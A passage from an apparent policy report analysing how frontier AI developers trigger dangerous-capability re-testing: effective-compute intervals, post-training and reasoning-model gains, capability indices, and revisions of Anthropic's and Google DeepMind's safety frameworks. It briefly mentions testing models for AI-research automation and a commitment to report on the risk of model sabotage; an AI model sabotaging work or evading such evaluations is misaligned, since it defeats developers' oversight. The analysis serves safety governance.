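Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, a is a constant, and α sets how quickly the loss falls. If the baseline model has a loss of L₁ and the new model has a loss of L₂, effective compute has risen by a factor of (L₁/L₂)^(1/α).

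With an α of 0.05, the three developers' intervals correspond to these changes:

| Rise in effective compute | Loss is multiplied by | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI) | 0.966 | 3.4% |
| Fourfold (Anthropic) | 0.933 | 6.7% |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind) | 0.914 | 8.6% |

Suppose the baseline model has a loss of 2.00 and the new one has a loss of 1.866. Effective compute has risen fourfold, regardless of how many calculations the new model's training took. If it took only twice as many as the baseline's, better methods account for the other factor of two.

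Because α is small, a slight error in the loss becomes a large error in effective compute. With these numbers, measuring the loss 1% too low would raise the estimate by about 22%.

The estimate of effective compute also depends on the value of α. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured α at 0.093, after subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. It cited an earlier study that found 0.154. If the remaining loss falls by 12%, effective compute has risen fourfold if α is 0.093, but only 2.3-fold if it is 0.154. Whether a model triggers Anthropic's tests could therefore depend on which value is used.

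### Choosing a baseline

The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing Transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

When a model's efficiency advantage grows with scale, measured progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that a series of modern models, each larger than the last, would gain 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs. The same models would have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers, and therefore no annual gain.

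The choice of baseline method can decide whether a trigger applies. Suppose a developer's new method has an α 30% higher than the old method's, and the developer triples its training compute. Effective compute rises by a factor of 3^1.3, or about 4.2, when measured against the old method, but by a factor of 3 when measured against the new one. A rule that requires new tests after a fourfold increase would apply only in the first case.

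The size of this effect in frontier models is uncertain because the experiments used Transformers that are tiny by current standards, with at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's post described the extrapolation to large models as heroic.

Outsiders have even more trouble, because they often don't know how much compute a developer used. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that put the annual gain in efficiency at roughly three- to fourfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses scores on a capability index and estimates a gain of about sixtyfold. That higher figure describes how fast the compute needed to match existing capabilities falls, so it may not apply at the frontier. With no increase in hardware, a threefold annual gain would trigger a fourfold rule about every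 15 months, and a sixtyfold gain would trigger it about every four months.

### Anthropic's two definitions

In 2023, Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic planned to track how capabilities grew with scale, using measures such as loss on a test set.

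Measuring loss takes little compute, and developers can follow it throughout pretraining. But loss is an average over many kinds of text, most of which have nothing to do with weapons or hacking. Suppose chemistry makes up 1% of the test set, and a model's loss on chemistry falls by 30% while everything else stays the same. Average loss falls by about 0.3%. With an α of 0.05, effective compute rises by only 6%.

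In the second version of its policy, introduced in October 2024, Anthropic tied the measure more closely to dangerous capabilities. In that version's May 2025 update, it planned to track performance on a weighted combination of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. If chemistry had a weight of 25% in the example above, the same improvement would cut the average loss by 7.5%, and effective compute would rise almost fivefold. The result therefore depends heavily on the weights, which Anthropic did not give in the policy. Anthropic called the measurement "an open research question" and said it might replace the metric.

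The second definition also covered only the performance of a pretrained model, whereas the 2023 wording had included improvements in fine-tuning, at least in principle. Anthropic instead measured fine-tuning and other elicitation methods in calendar time, with six months per round of evaluations, because it had no metric for their effects.

### What post-training can add

Davidson, Denain and colleagues had already tried to measure those effects in units of compute. Their 2023 paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed post-training enhancements, which are improvements made to a model after its initial training. For each enhancement, they estimated how much training compute the model would have needed to do equally well without it, and divided this by the compute actually used to train the model. They called this ratio the compute-equivalent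 gain.

The estimates came from published results rather than new experiments, and were often only lower bounds. For instance, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the fine-tuning was equivalent to increasing training compute more than twentyfold.

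| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; little or none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark; about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | About 10 times |
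| An agent that tests and revises its code | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on maths | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaner scientific data | About 5 on science; over 67 on maths | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many other tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

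Most of the gains were above fivefold, and the fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Most of these techniques therefore fell under the 1% limit in Anthropic's 2023 policy, although the cleaner scientific data would have cost too much to do so.

Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure. They expected inventors to choose benchmarks on which their techniques did well. Some of the larger models in the comparisons had also been trained on too little data for their size, which exaggerated the benefit of the enhancements. And if extra training compute barely helps on a benchmark, even a modest improvement there produces an enormous ratio. One estimate for a maths model was 1.2 million. The ratio has no meaning for tasks that an ordinary model can't do at all, such as controlling laboratory equipment.

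The gains were also narrower than those from a bigger training run, which tends to improve a model at almost everything. Giving a model a calculator, for instance, helps it with arithmetic and little else. But the researchers pointed out that people could apply similar techniques to dangerous subjects, such as by training a model to check plans for biological experiments.

Even a fivefold gain, at the low end of the study's range, would use up most of Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer. Let T again be the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. A model tested just below T/6 is under the warning level, so it passes. Someone then discovers a technique worth a fivefold increase in compute, which takes the model to almost 5T/6. Its pretraining compute is unchanged, so the fourfold rule doesn't require a new test. Scaling up to about 1.2 times as much compute would then make the model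 dangerous, but the rule wouldn't require a test until the model reached about 3.3T.

A test every three months might catch this in time. Without one, the developer would need a 30-fold buffer to keep the 1.5-fold margin Anthropic had wanted (4 for the interval × 5 for the new technique × 1.5 for the margin). This is a worst case, since it assumes that the technique helps with the dangerous task and that the evaluators hadn't already used it.

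### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. Developers use reinforcement learning to train such models to work through a problem at length before answering. The extra training and the longer time spent on each question both improve performance, and neither requires a larger pretraining run.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of the improvement in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to calculate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The result was about nine times as much for a set of difficult science questions, and on the order of ten times as much across three maths and science benchmarks. Their central estimate for Anthropic's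 models was similar, but the range was 1 to 100 times.

Ho and Berg thought the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from. A rule based on raw compute would therefore have shown an increase of at most 1.2-fold, and one based on pretraining loss would have shown none, since pretraining was already over. But the improvement on these benchmarks exceeded both Anthropic's fourfold interval and its sixfold buffer.

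Developers could in principle still use effective compute if they measured the finished model on relevant tasks, as Ho and Berg did, but the result would differ for each task. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked, but a large improvement on some maths tests.

How much of the gain comes from longer thinking matters for testing. Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they assumed was its starting point. They attributed roughly half the gain to training and half to thinking. But even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote about twice as much as the older one.

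The philosopher Toby Ord corrected for this in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* (2025) by comparing the two models at equal lengths. On one maths benchmark, training added 6 percentage points and longer thinking added 28. Across three benchmarks, longer thinking accounted for 63% to 92% of the improvement. Ord's result is more convincing than an even split, but it comes from one pair of models and partly depends on the shape of the trend line.

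If Ord is right, the same model can have very different amounts of effective compute depending on how long its users let it think. Evaluators who set a low limit on thinking will underestimate what a wealthy attacker could do. If the developer later raises the limit, earlier results may no longer hold, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

Post-training has also become a larger part of development. Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). It concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less total compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. SemiAnalysis's *RL environments and RL for science* said that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base. If so, a measure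 based only on pretraining would not have risen during 18 months of progress.

Pretraining still limits what the later stages can achieve. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained small models on puzzles with 11 compute budgets. Among models of the same size, those with more pretraining also did better after fine-tuning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that post-training can only draw out abilities a model has already acquired. If so, pretraining compute would be a guide to a model's potential, but not to how much of it people have drawn out.

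Nobody outside the companies can yet say how much each of these sources contributes to today's frontier gains. Epoch AI's 2026 post on software progress found too little public data on post-training compute to estimate even a growth trend. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord's later work, also found the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin.

### Steady growth or sudden jumps

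Any buffer measured in effective compute relies on dangerous abilities growing fairly steadily as effective compute increases. Loss falls steadily over large ranges of compute, and scores in the puzzle experiments kept improving as pretraining increased over a thousandfold range. But loss measures ordinary prediction and the puzzle experiments used small models, so performance on dangerous tasks may scale differently.

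One reason is that such tasks often have many steps. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the attack in 12% of attempts. At 95% it will succeed in 36%, and at 99% in 82%. A gradual improvement in the underlying ability therefore looks sudden to the attacker. Evaluators could get an earlier warning by scoring the individual steps.

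Post-training can also produce jumps in capability because some techniques work only on models above a certain size. Davidson and colleagues noted that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools, and that step-by-step reasoning usually helped larger models more. A developer could scale up a model gradually and find that a previously useless technique now works.

The best recent evidence of jumps comes from cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest increases in cyber capability since it began testing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and found a major advance in writing exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier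 trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

A large rise in effective compute could have caused these jumps between releases, so they don't prove that the ability jumped at a particular level of compute. But they show that predictions based on a trend over time can be wrong by several months in a dangerous field, an error longer than Anthropic's original three-month testing interval.

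### Other ways to measure change

A capability index avoids some of these problems by measuring the finished model. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and can score a model that has results for only some of them. The score includes gains from post-training, and developers can use it without knowing how much compute went into a model. A framework could require new safety evaluations when the score rises by a set number of points. For scale, the best models with public weights trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points, or about four months, in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

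A single score can hide the change that matters, though. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. The order was reversed on software engineering, where Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. Epoch publishes separate indices for maths, software and cybersecurity, and a trigger based on the relevant index would be safer than one based on the overall score. Epoch also notes that the index ranks tasks by how difficult they are for AI models, not for people. An eight-point rise isn't enough to tell whether a model can now help a novice do something dangerous.

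Anthropic has built its own version of the index from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the methods notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To check whether progress is speeding up, Anthropic fits one line to the scores of its earlier models and another to those of its later models, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 suggests acceleration. Outsiders can't compare Anthropic's scores directly with Epoch's, so they would have to trust the company to say when a trigger based on Anthropic's scores had applied.

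Another measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It has a clearer practical meaning than loss or index points, and it includes the effect of tools and agent software. Anthropic used a related idea in its second policy. If a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, the company would conclude that the model hadn't reached its thresholds for automating AI research.

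Time horizons suit that risk because AI research involves a lot of programming. They are much less useful for biological weapons, where a model could be dangerous by correctly answering a few short questions for someone who does the long laboratory work.

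## Anthropic's "notably more capable" test, October 2024 to February 2026

On October 15, 2024, Anthropic replaced its first Responsible Scaling Policy with version 2.0. It kept the fourfold rise in effective compute as a trigger but extended the time limit from three months to six. It also split the work into two stages, with a quick check to decide whether a model needed full testing. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company called this a "more flexible and nuanced approach". The rule lasted until Anthropic switched to regular Risk Reports in February 2026.

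### The preliminary assessment

Anthropic promised to "routinely" carry out preliminary assessments of its new and existing models. The aim was to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic's full round of dangerous-capability testing. A model qualified if it met either of two conditions:

- Its performance on automated tests in risk-relevant domains had improved by the equivalent of at least a fourfold rise in effective compute.
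- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

Anthropic measured the second condition in calendar time, so six months were enough to require full testing even if nobody had found a better technique.

The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a comprehensive assessment. This let Anthropic respond to changes that met neither condition, such as a new kind of reinforcement learning that made a recently tested model much better at chemistry. But the policy didn't list any circumstances in which the officer had to order one.

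If a model met neither condition and the officer didn't intervene, Anthropic didn't have to test it further. For example, if a new model had 3.9 times the effective compute of the last fully tested one and was ready five months after that model's assessment, Anthropic could have released it after only the preliminary assessment.

The 2024 policy set capability thresholds only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for the automation of AI research. For cyberattacks, Anthropic made a looser commitment to test models either before or after deployment, and it hoped to publish updates about every six months.

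### What the fixed comparison model achieved

Anthropic didn't name a comparison model in version 1.0. In version 2.0, it chose the last model that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. Small updates since that assessment were therefore counted together, even if a preliminary assessment had taken place in between.

Suppose Anthropic finishes a comprehensive assessment on January 1 and then produces an update every six weeks, each with 1.7 times the effective compute of the one before. The first update has 1.7 times the effective compute of the tested model, the second 2.9 times and the third 4.9 times. The third, in early May, therefore needs a comprehensive assessment. If the updates instead come every two months and each adds 20%, the third has 1.7 times the effective compute of the tested model, but it arrives at the start of July, when the six-month condition applies.

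Anthropic compared a new model with the last one it had assessed, which wasn't necessarily its most capable. If it had fully tested a large model and then a small one, the next large model might have been four times above the small one but no better than the first. That would have caused some unnecessary testing, but it wouldn't have let a dangerous model through.

A more serious limitation is that the fourfold figure stayed the same however close the comparison model was to a capability threshold. Anthropic addressed this in a footnote. If a model was found to be just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. This was a sensible response, but it was again optional.

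### Which condition came first

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the number of months it takes to rise fourfold is:

12 × ln 4 / ln g

At ninefold growth a year, a fourfold rise takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month condition applies first. The two conditions would be met at the same time if growth were sixteenfold a year, because a fourfold rise would then take six months.

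| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to rise fourfold | Rise after six months | Condition met first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 7.6 months | 3.0 times | Six months |
| 11.8 times | 6.7 months | 3.4 times | Six months |
| 16 times | 6.0 months | 4.0 times | Both together |
| 35 times | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | Fourfold rise |
| 1,000 times | 2.4 months | 32 times | Fourfold rise |

The ninefold figure is only an illustration, but Anthropic published its own rough estimates in another footnote. It assumed that from 2018 to 2024, the compute used to train frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed a further 2.8-fold, and post-training enhancements another threefold. Together, these multiply to about 35-fold a year. But Anthropic planned to measure effective compute on pretrained models, which excludes post-training enhancements and gives 11.8-fold a year.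 At that rate, the six-month condition would usually apply about three weeks before the fourfold one.

The last row of the table shows the pace of progress that would meet Anthropic's capability threshold for dramatically accelerated AI research. If the metric captured all of that progress, a model would need new tests after about ten weeks, and effective compute would grow by another factor of 1.8 during a month of testing.

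These calculations assume smooth growth, but a developer's effective compute tends to jump when it trains a new base model. In practice, the fourfold condition was most useful for catching a big new model soon after the last assessment, and the six-month condition was most useful for catching a long series of small improvements.

A model could also gain from both sources at once without meeting either condition, as under Google DeepMind's first rule. If post-training improves a model threefold a year, six months of it gives an improvement of about 1.73-fold. A model just under both limits could have improved almost 6.9-fold (4 × 1.73) since the last comprehensive assessment. Under the old three-month limit, the same calculation gives 5.3-fold. By this estimate, the first policy's sixfold safety buffer was large enough for the old interval but would have been too small for the new one. The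 threefold figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Anthropic called it informal, and Zach Stein-Perlman, who had criticised Google DeepMind's framework earlier that year, thought it might be too high.

### The comprehensive assessment

In the second stage, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold unless someone made a surprising advance in widely accessible post-training techniques. A technique counted as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. Anthropic wanted this margin because, in the months after the tests, customers might fine-tune the model or someone might steal and improve it.

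The assessment had four parts:

1. **Threat models.** Evaluators worked out the most likely and most harmful ways to misuse the model, including who might do it, how, and which abilities they would need from the model. They also had to argue that they hadn't left out any route that carried substantial risk.
2. **Evaluations.** They ran tests that could give strong evidence that the model lacked those abilities. They had to explain the results and check that a low score reflected the model's limits rather than a badly designed test.
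3. **Elicitation.** They tested versions of the model without safety training, and considered what a realistic attacker could add through fine-tuning, expert prompts and agent software. At a minimum, they fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.
4. **Forecasting.** They estimated how much further training and better elicitation would raise the scores before the next round.

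The forecasts replaced the old buffer. For instance, if a model could do 30% of the steps in a dangerous task, evaluators might predict that its successor would do 45% by the next round. Decision-makers could then judge whether that left a large enough safety margin. But the forecasts were informal, and Anthropic didn't specify how large the margin had to be.

Anthropic wanted to complete the tests and reach a decision "ideally" within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. Staff compiled the evidence in an internal Capability Report, where they argued that the thresholds were sufficiently far away and made recommendations about deployment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Before going ahead with a release, they had to share the report and any feedback on it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

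If Anthropic couldn't make a convincing case that a model had not passed the threshold, it would act as though the model had. It would strengthen its safeguards and then check whether the model also needed the next level of protection. The company expected that it might be unable to rule out a danger for a long time, even if no test showed that a model was close to it. This was an improvement on the first policy, under which doubt alone did not lead to more protection and a model was cleared unless it passed a specified test. However, the same two executives who wanted to release a model also judged whether the doubt was serious enough to require more protection.

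### Why Anthropic changed the interval and dropped the buffer

Anthropic said it moved to six months because a three-month schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict confidently how large a buffer it needed. It also removed the rule that evaluators should consider techniques using up to 1% of training compute, and instead asked them to match the effort they expected from a real adversary.

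Some of these changes followed from the company's first review of its own compliance. Anthropic reported four shortfalls:

- It finished its most recent round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had used the extra time to improve elicitation.
- It replaced the example tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which the old wording might have required.
- Some evaluations left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
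- In one domain, it hadn't designed the tests to provide the sixfold buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk, and that it needed a more flexible policy and a better process for tracking compliance.

The three-day delay is the easiest problem to measure and the least important. The missing elicitation techniques could have mattered much more. Davidson and colleagues estimated that step-by-step reasoning alone was often worth more than the whole buffer. A developer learns little from an on-schedule test that misses a gain of that size.

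Stein-Perlman rejected Anthropic's claim that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, because Anthropic's earlier report on Claude 3 Opus had said the company expected it had substantially under-elicited that model. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the new policy, clarified that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the model was far enough from the thresholds for this not to matter. Stein-Perlman had already agreed that better elicitation probably wouldn't have taken the model past a threshold. However, distance from the thresholds only makes under-elicitation acceptable while models remain far below them.

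When it made the admission about the buffer, Anthropic considered the risk small because capabilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale. It acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions later, but it had removed the only number in the policy that specified how early a warning should come.

### The objection to "routinely"

In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), Stein-Perlman argued that the new timing rule had a gap because Anthropic would discover that a model had met a condition only through a preliminary assessment, and "routinely" didn't specify how often it would do one. He wanted Anthropic simply to promise a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

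The Anthropic team member replied that the policy already promised this. Stein-Perlman answered that if "routinely" meant every two months, Anthropic might check a model after 5.5 months, find that it met neither condition, and not check again until 7.5 months had passed. Testing and the final decision could take another month. At 11.8-fold annual growth, effective compute would have risen 5.7-fold by then. The fourfold condition wouldn't have helped, because it relied on the same checks.

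Another reader suggested that Anthropic had meant to specify when an assessment should start rather than finish. The first policy implied that each round had to finish within three months of the last, which is awkward when nobody knows how long the tests will take. This reader thought the change was very reasonable, but agreed that it didn't amount to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

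Stein-Perlman compares companies' commitments, and the loose wording made it harder for him to state what Anthropic had promised. He also wanted the policy to pass the "LeCun test": it should still work if adopted by a company whose leaders doubt the risks, as the prominent AI scientist Yann LeCun does. Such a company could postpone its routine checks indefinitely without breaking the rule. Both problems worried him more than the possibility that Anthropic itself would test too rarely. One extra sentence would have fixed the wording, but Anthropic kept "routinely" in both later updates.

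Stein-Perlman thought a six-month interval was fine for the time being. But he thought that as models came closer to being dangerous and progress sped up, people should become uncomfortable relying on tests from several months earlier instead of testing the final model before release. He recognised, though, that testing every final model would delay releases and give companies a reason to rush.

### Criticism that the policy had become vaguer

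Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, made a broader criticism, which readers quoted in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. He argued that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with vague descriptions and was in effect asking the public to trust it. The first policy had defined one danger level as a 50% success rate on autonomy tasks. The second described abilities such as fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, and left Anthropic to show that a model didn't have them. Papadatos had expected the policy to become more specific over time, and worried that the company could change its danger thresholds as its models improved.

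One commenter agreed that the policy was vaguer but pointed out that the old thresholds hadn't been very precise either. For example, Stein-Perlman had believed that the 50% figure applied to five listed tasks, and had accused Anthropic of later treating this danger level as a mere early warning. Stein-Perlman withdrew the accusation in the same discussion, after another reader went through the text and concluded that the five tasks were only examples of a much wider range. The definition did little to hold Anthropic to account if someone who studies these policies closely could misread it for a year.

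Five tasks were also too few for a strong test. A model that can do exactly half of all such tasks has a 50% chance of passing no more than two of five chosen at random, which wouldn't have set off the warning. Anthropic said it abandoned fixed tests because they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. These are convincing reasons to drop fixed tests, but dropping them makes independent review more important, because outsiders can no longer compare a result with a score that the company chose beforehand.

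Stein-Perlman therefore wanted strong outside auditing. An Anthropic employee replied that no outside organisation could yet do it. A commenter from METR acknowledged METR's limited capacity, but said that companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle.

SaferAI's later study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), examined the wording of twelve companies' frameworks in more detail and scored them on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. It also found that some commitments across the industry had weakened without clear justification, and that vague language made it hard to tell whether companies had kept their promises.

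The first of these findings applies only partly to Anthropic's 2024 rewrite, since the company published a change log with reasons for the longer interval and the missing buffer. The second fits better, because an outsider could count six months between published assessments but couldn't check the fourfold condition without Anthropic's test data and the weights it gave to each subject. The scores should be read with some caution, because they mostly reflect whether a document contains a commitment, not how well the company carries it out.

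### Versions 2.1 and 2.2

Anthropic updated the policy twice in 2025, in March and May, without changing the trigger. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the two conditions, the comparison model, the officer's discretion, the one-month target and the four parts of the comprehensive assessment.

Version 2.1 changed what evaluators had to look for. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and split its threshold for AI research into two. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic also promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. In version 2.2, it narrowed the range of insiders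 its security measures had to stop.

Anthropic found it steadily harder to rule out that its models had reached the lower AI research threshold. In February 2026, it explained that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. It had therefore added another trigger outside the policy when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, committing to write a report on the risk of sabotage by every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities.

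## Google DeepMind's revisions, February 2025 to April 2026

Google DeepMind dropped its sixfold and three-month intervals on February 4, 2025, less than nine months after it announced them. It has revised its framework twice since then, each time describing in more detail how it decides whether a model needs new tests. But none of the three revised versions specifies a number of months between tests or how large an improvement must be to require new ones.

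| Version | When Google DeepMind runs a full round of tests | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 17, 2024 | Every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress (an aim) | Not stated |
| 2.0, February 4, 2025 | "Regularly", and after an "exceptional increase in capabilities" | "Previous models" |
| 3.0, September 22, 2025 | At a new model's first external deployment, then after "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | Not stated |
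| 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Before a new model's first external deployment, then after a material increase that could also undermine the case for accepting the model's risks | The last checkpoint to go through a full assessment |

### Version 2.0: testing "regularly"

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly" to see whether they were approaching a Critical Capability Level. It also intended to evaluate any of these models that might be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones.

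The word "regularly", like Anthropic's "routinely", sets no real limit. The second condition is hard to meet, because a model can be clearly better than its predecessor without being exceptional.

Google DeepMind explained in footnotes why it had removed autonomy as a separate risk and simplified its process for deployment safeguards, but it gave no reason for removing the intervals. The recent arrival of reasoning models, whose gains came mostly after pretraining, may have contributed to that decision.

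### How alert thresholds work

Google DeepMind still relies on early warning evaluations, each based on a specific threat, such as a cyberattack on a major target. In version 2.0, it began using the term "alert threshold" for the level of performance that triggers a warning.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that the model solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, which put it over the alert threshold. It completed none of the 13 challenges in a newer set, and the company concluded that the model hadn't reached the critical level.

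The longer the wait until the next tests, the lower the alert threshold has to be. Suppose a critical level corresponds to a score of 80 on some test, and new models improve by 5 points a month. The alert threshold then has to be 60 or lower if the next round is four months away, and 40 or lower if it is eight months away. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or move the threshold if progress becomes too fast for the existing gap between the threshold and the critical level.

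Outsiders can't do this calculation for Gemini because they don't know the interval between tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that the company tests "at a fixed cadence and when a significant capability jump is detected". The company reasons that if a model stays below an alert threshold, it can assume that no model developed before the next regular round will reach the critical level. That works only if the buffer matches the interval, and neither the model card nor version 3.0 of the framework, then in force, gave the interval. Google DeepMind may well have an unpublished schedule.

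The glossary in version 3.1 adds to the doubt because it describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, a much weaker buffer than the sixfold one of 2024.

When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on better security for the model's weights and on safeguards against misuse. The three versions differ on what else can follow:

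- **Version 2.0** allowed for a hold on deployment or further development if the available safeguards might not be enough.
- **Version 3.0** left out that sentence. Instead, it listed conditions under which the company would accept the risk of developing or deploying a model that had reached a critical level. If a model was still far from that level, the plan could add more tests.
- **Version 3.1** lets the company respond by changing the alert threshold itself, if the model is still far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable.

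The option in version 3.1 resembles Anthropic's 2023 rule for overcautious tests, but Anthropic's rule required board approval, whereas Google DeepMind doesn't say who would approve a new threshold. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), archived by AGORA, required bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council to approve the response plan, while versions 3.0 and 3.1 mention only an "appropriate governance function".

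A new version of the framework can also move the thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro, tested under version 3.0, did not, although it scored higher on one set of biology benchmarks. Google DeepMind said the new method was better calibrated to real-world harm, and it kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. That explanation may be right, but the change in method means readers can't use the alerts to track progress from one model to the next.

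### Version 3.0: first releases and material changes

Version 3.0 was the first to tie testing to releases. Google DeepMind promised a risk assessment for the first external deployment of each new frontier model. Later versions of that model would need another if they had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This duty would last until the company retired the model or deployed a more capable one.

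Google DeepMind would run ordinary capability tests, in areas such as coding, reasoning and languages, to find out whether a model had changed enough. It might run them when a pretraining or post-training run finished, and on several candidates for the same release. The company would use the results to decide whether the dangerous-capability tests, which took more resources, were necessary, much as Anthropic did with its preliminary assessments. Unlike Anthropic, Google DeepMind set no number to compare the results with and used only the word "material" as its standard.

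The company also allowed itself to reuse any step of a previous assessment that was "still appropriate". With Gemini 3 Pro, it ran its full set of weapons tests on a similar earlier version. It then found no material capability change in the final version, ran a limited number of extra tests on it as a precaution, and relied on the earlier results. This saves time when a company is most eager to release its model, but the reliability of the result depends on the company's judgement that the two versions are alike.

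The new wording was firmer in one respect. Google DeepMind had written in 2024 that it was "aiming" to test its models, and in February 2025 that it "intended" to, but now it wrote that "we conduct a risk assessment". This partly answered Zach Stein-Perlman's objection to the first version. Outsiders can also see when a model is first released, so they can check whether a report came with it.

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had drawn on lessons from using earlier versions. They said it had sharpened the critical levels to identify the threats that deserve the strictest treatment, and had explained its risk assessment in more detail. They didn't discuss why a material change was a better trigger than a fixed interval.

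The sharper definitions in version 3.0 contained fewer numbers. In version 2.0, one critical level for cyberattacks was a tenfold reduction in an attacker's costs, and one for AI research used a doubling of the pace of progress as an example. Version 3.0 replaced these with "additional expected harm at severe scale" and progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It is better to measure harm than cost, but an alert threshold is harder to set when the critical level above it has no number.

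The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which compares AI companies' safety practices, concluded that the frameworks of five developers, including Google DeepMind, "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

### Version 3.1: a comparison model and a second condition

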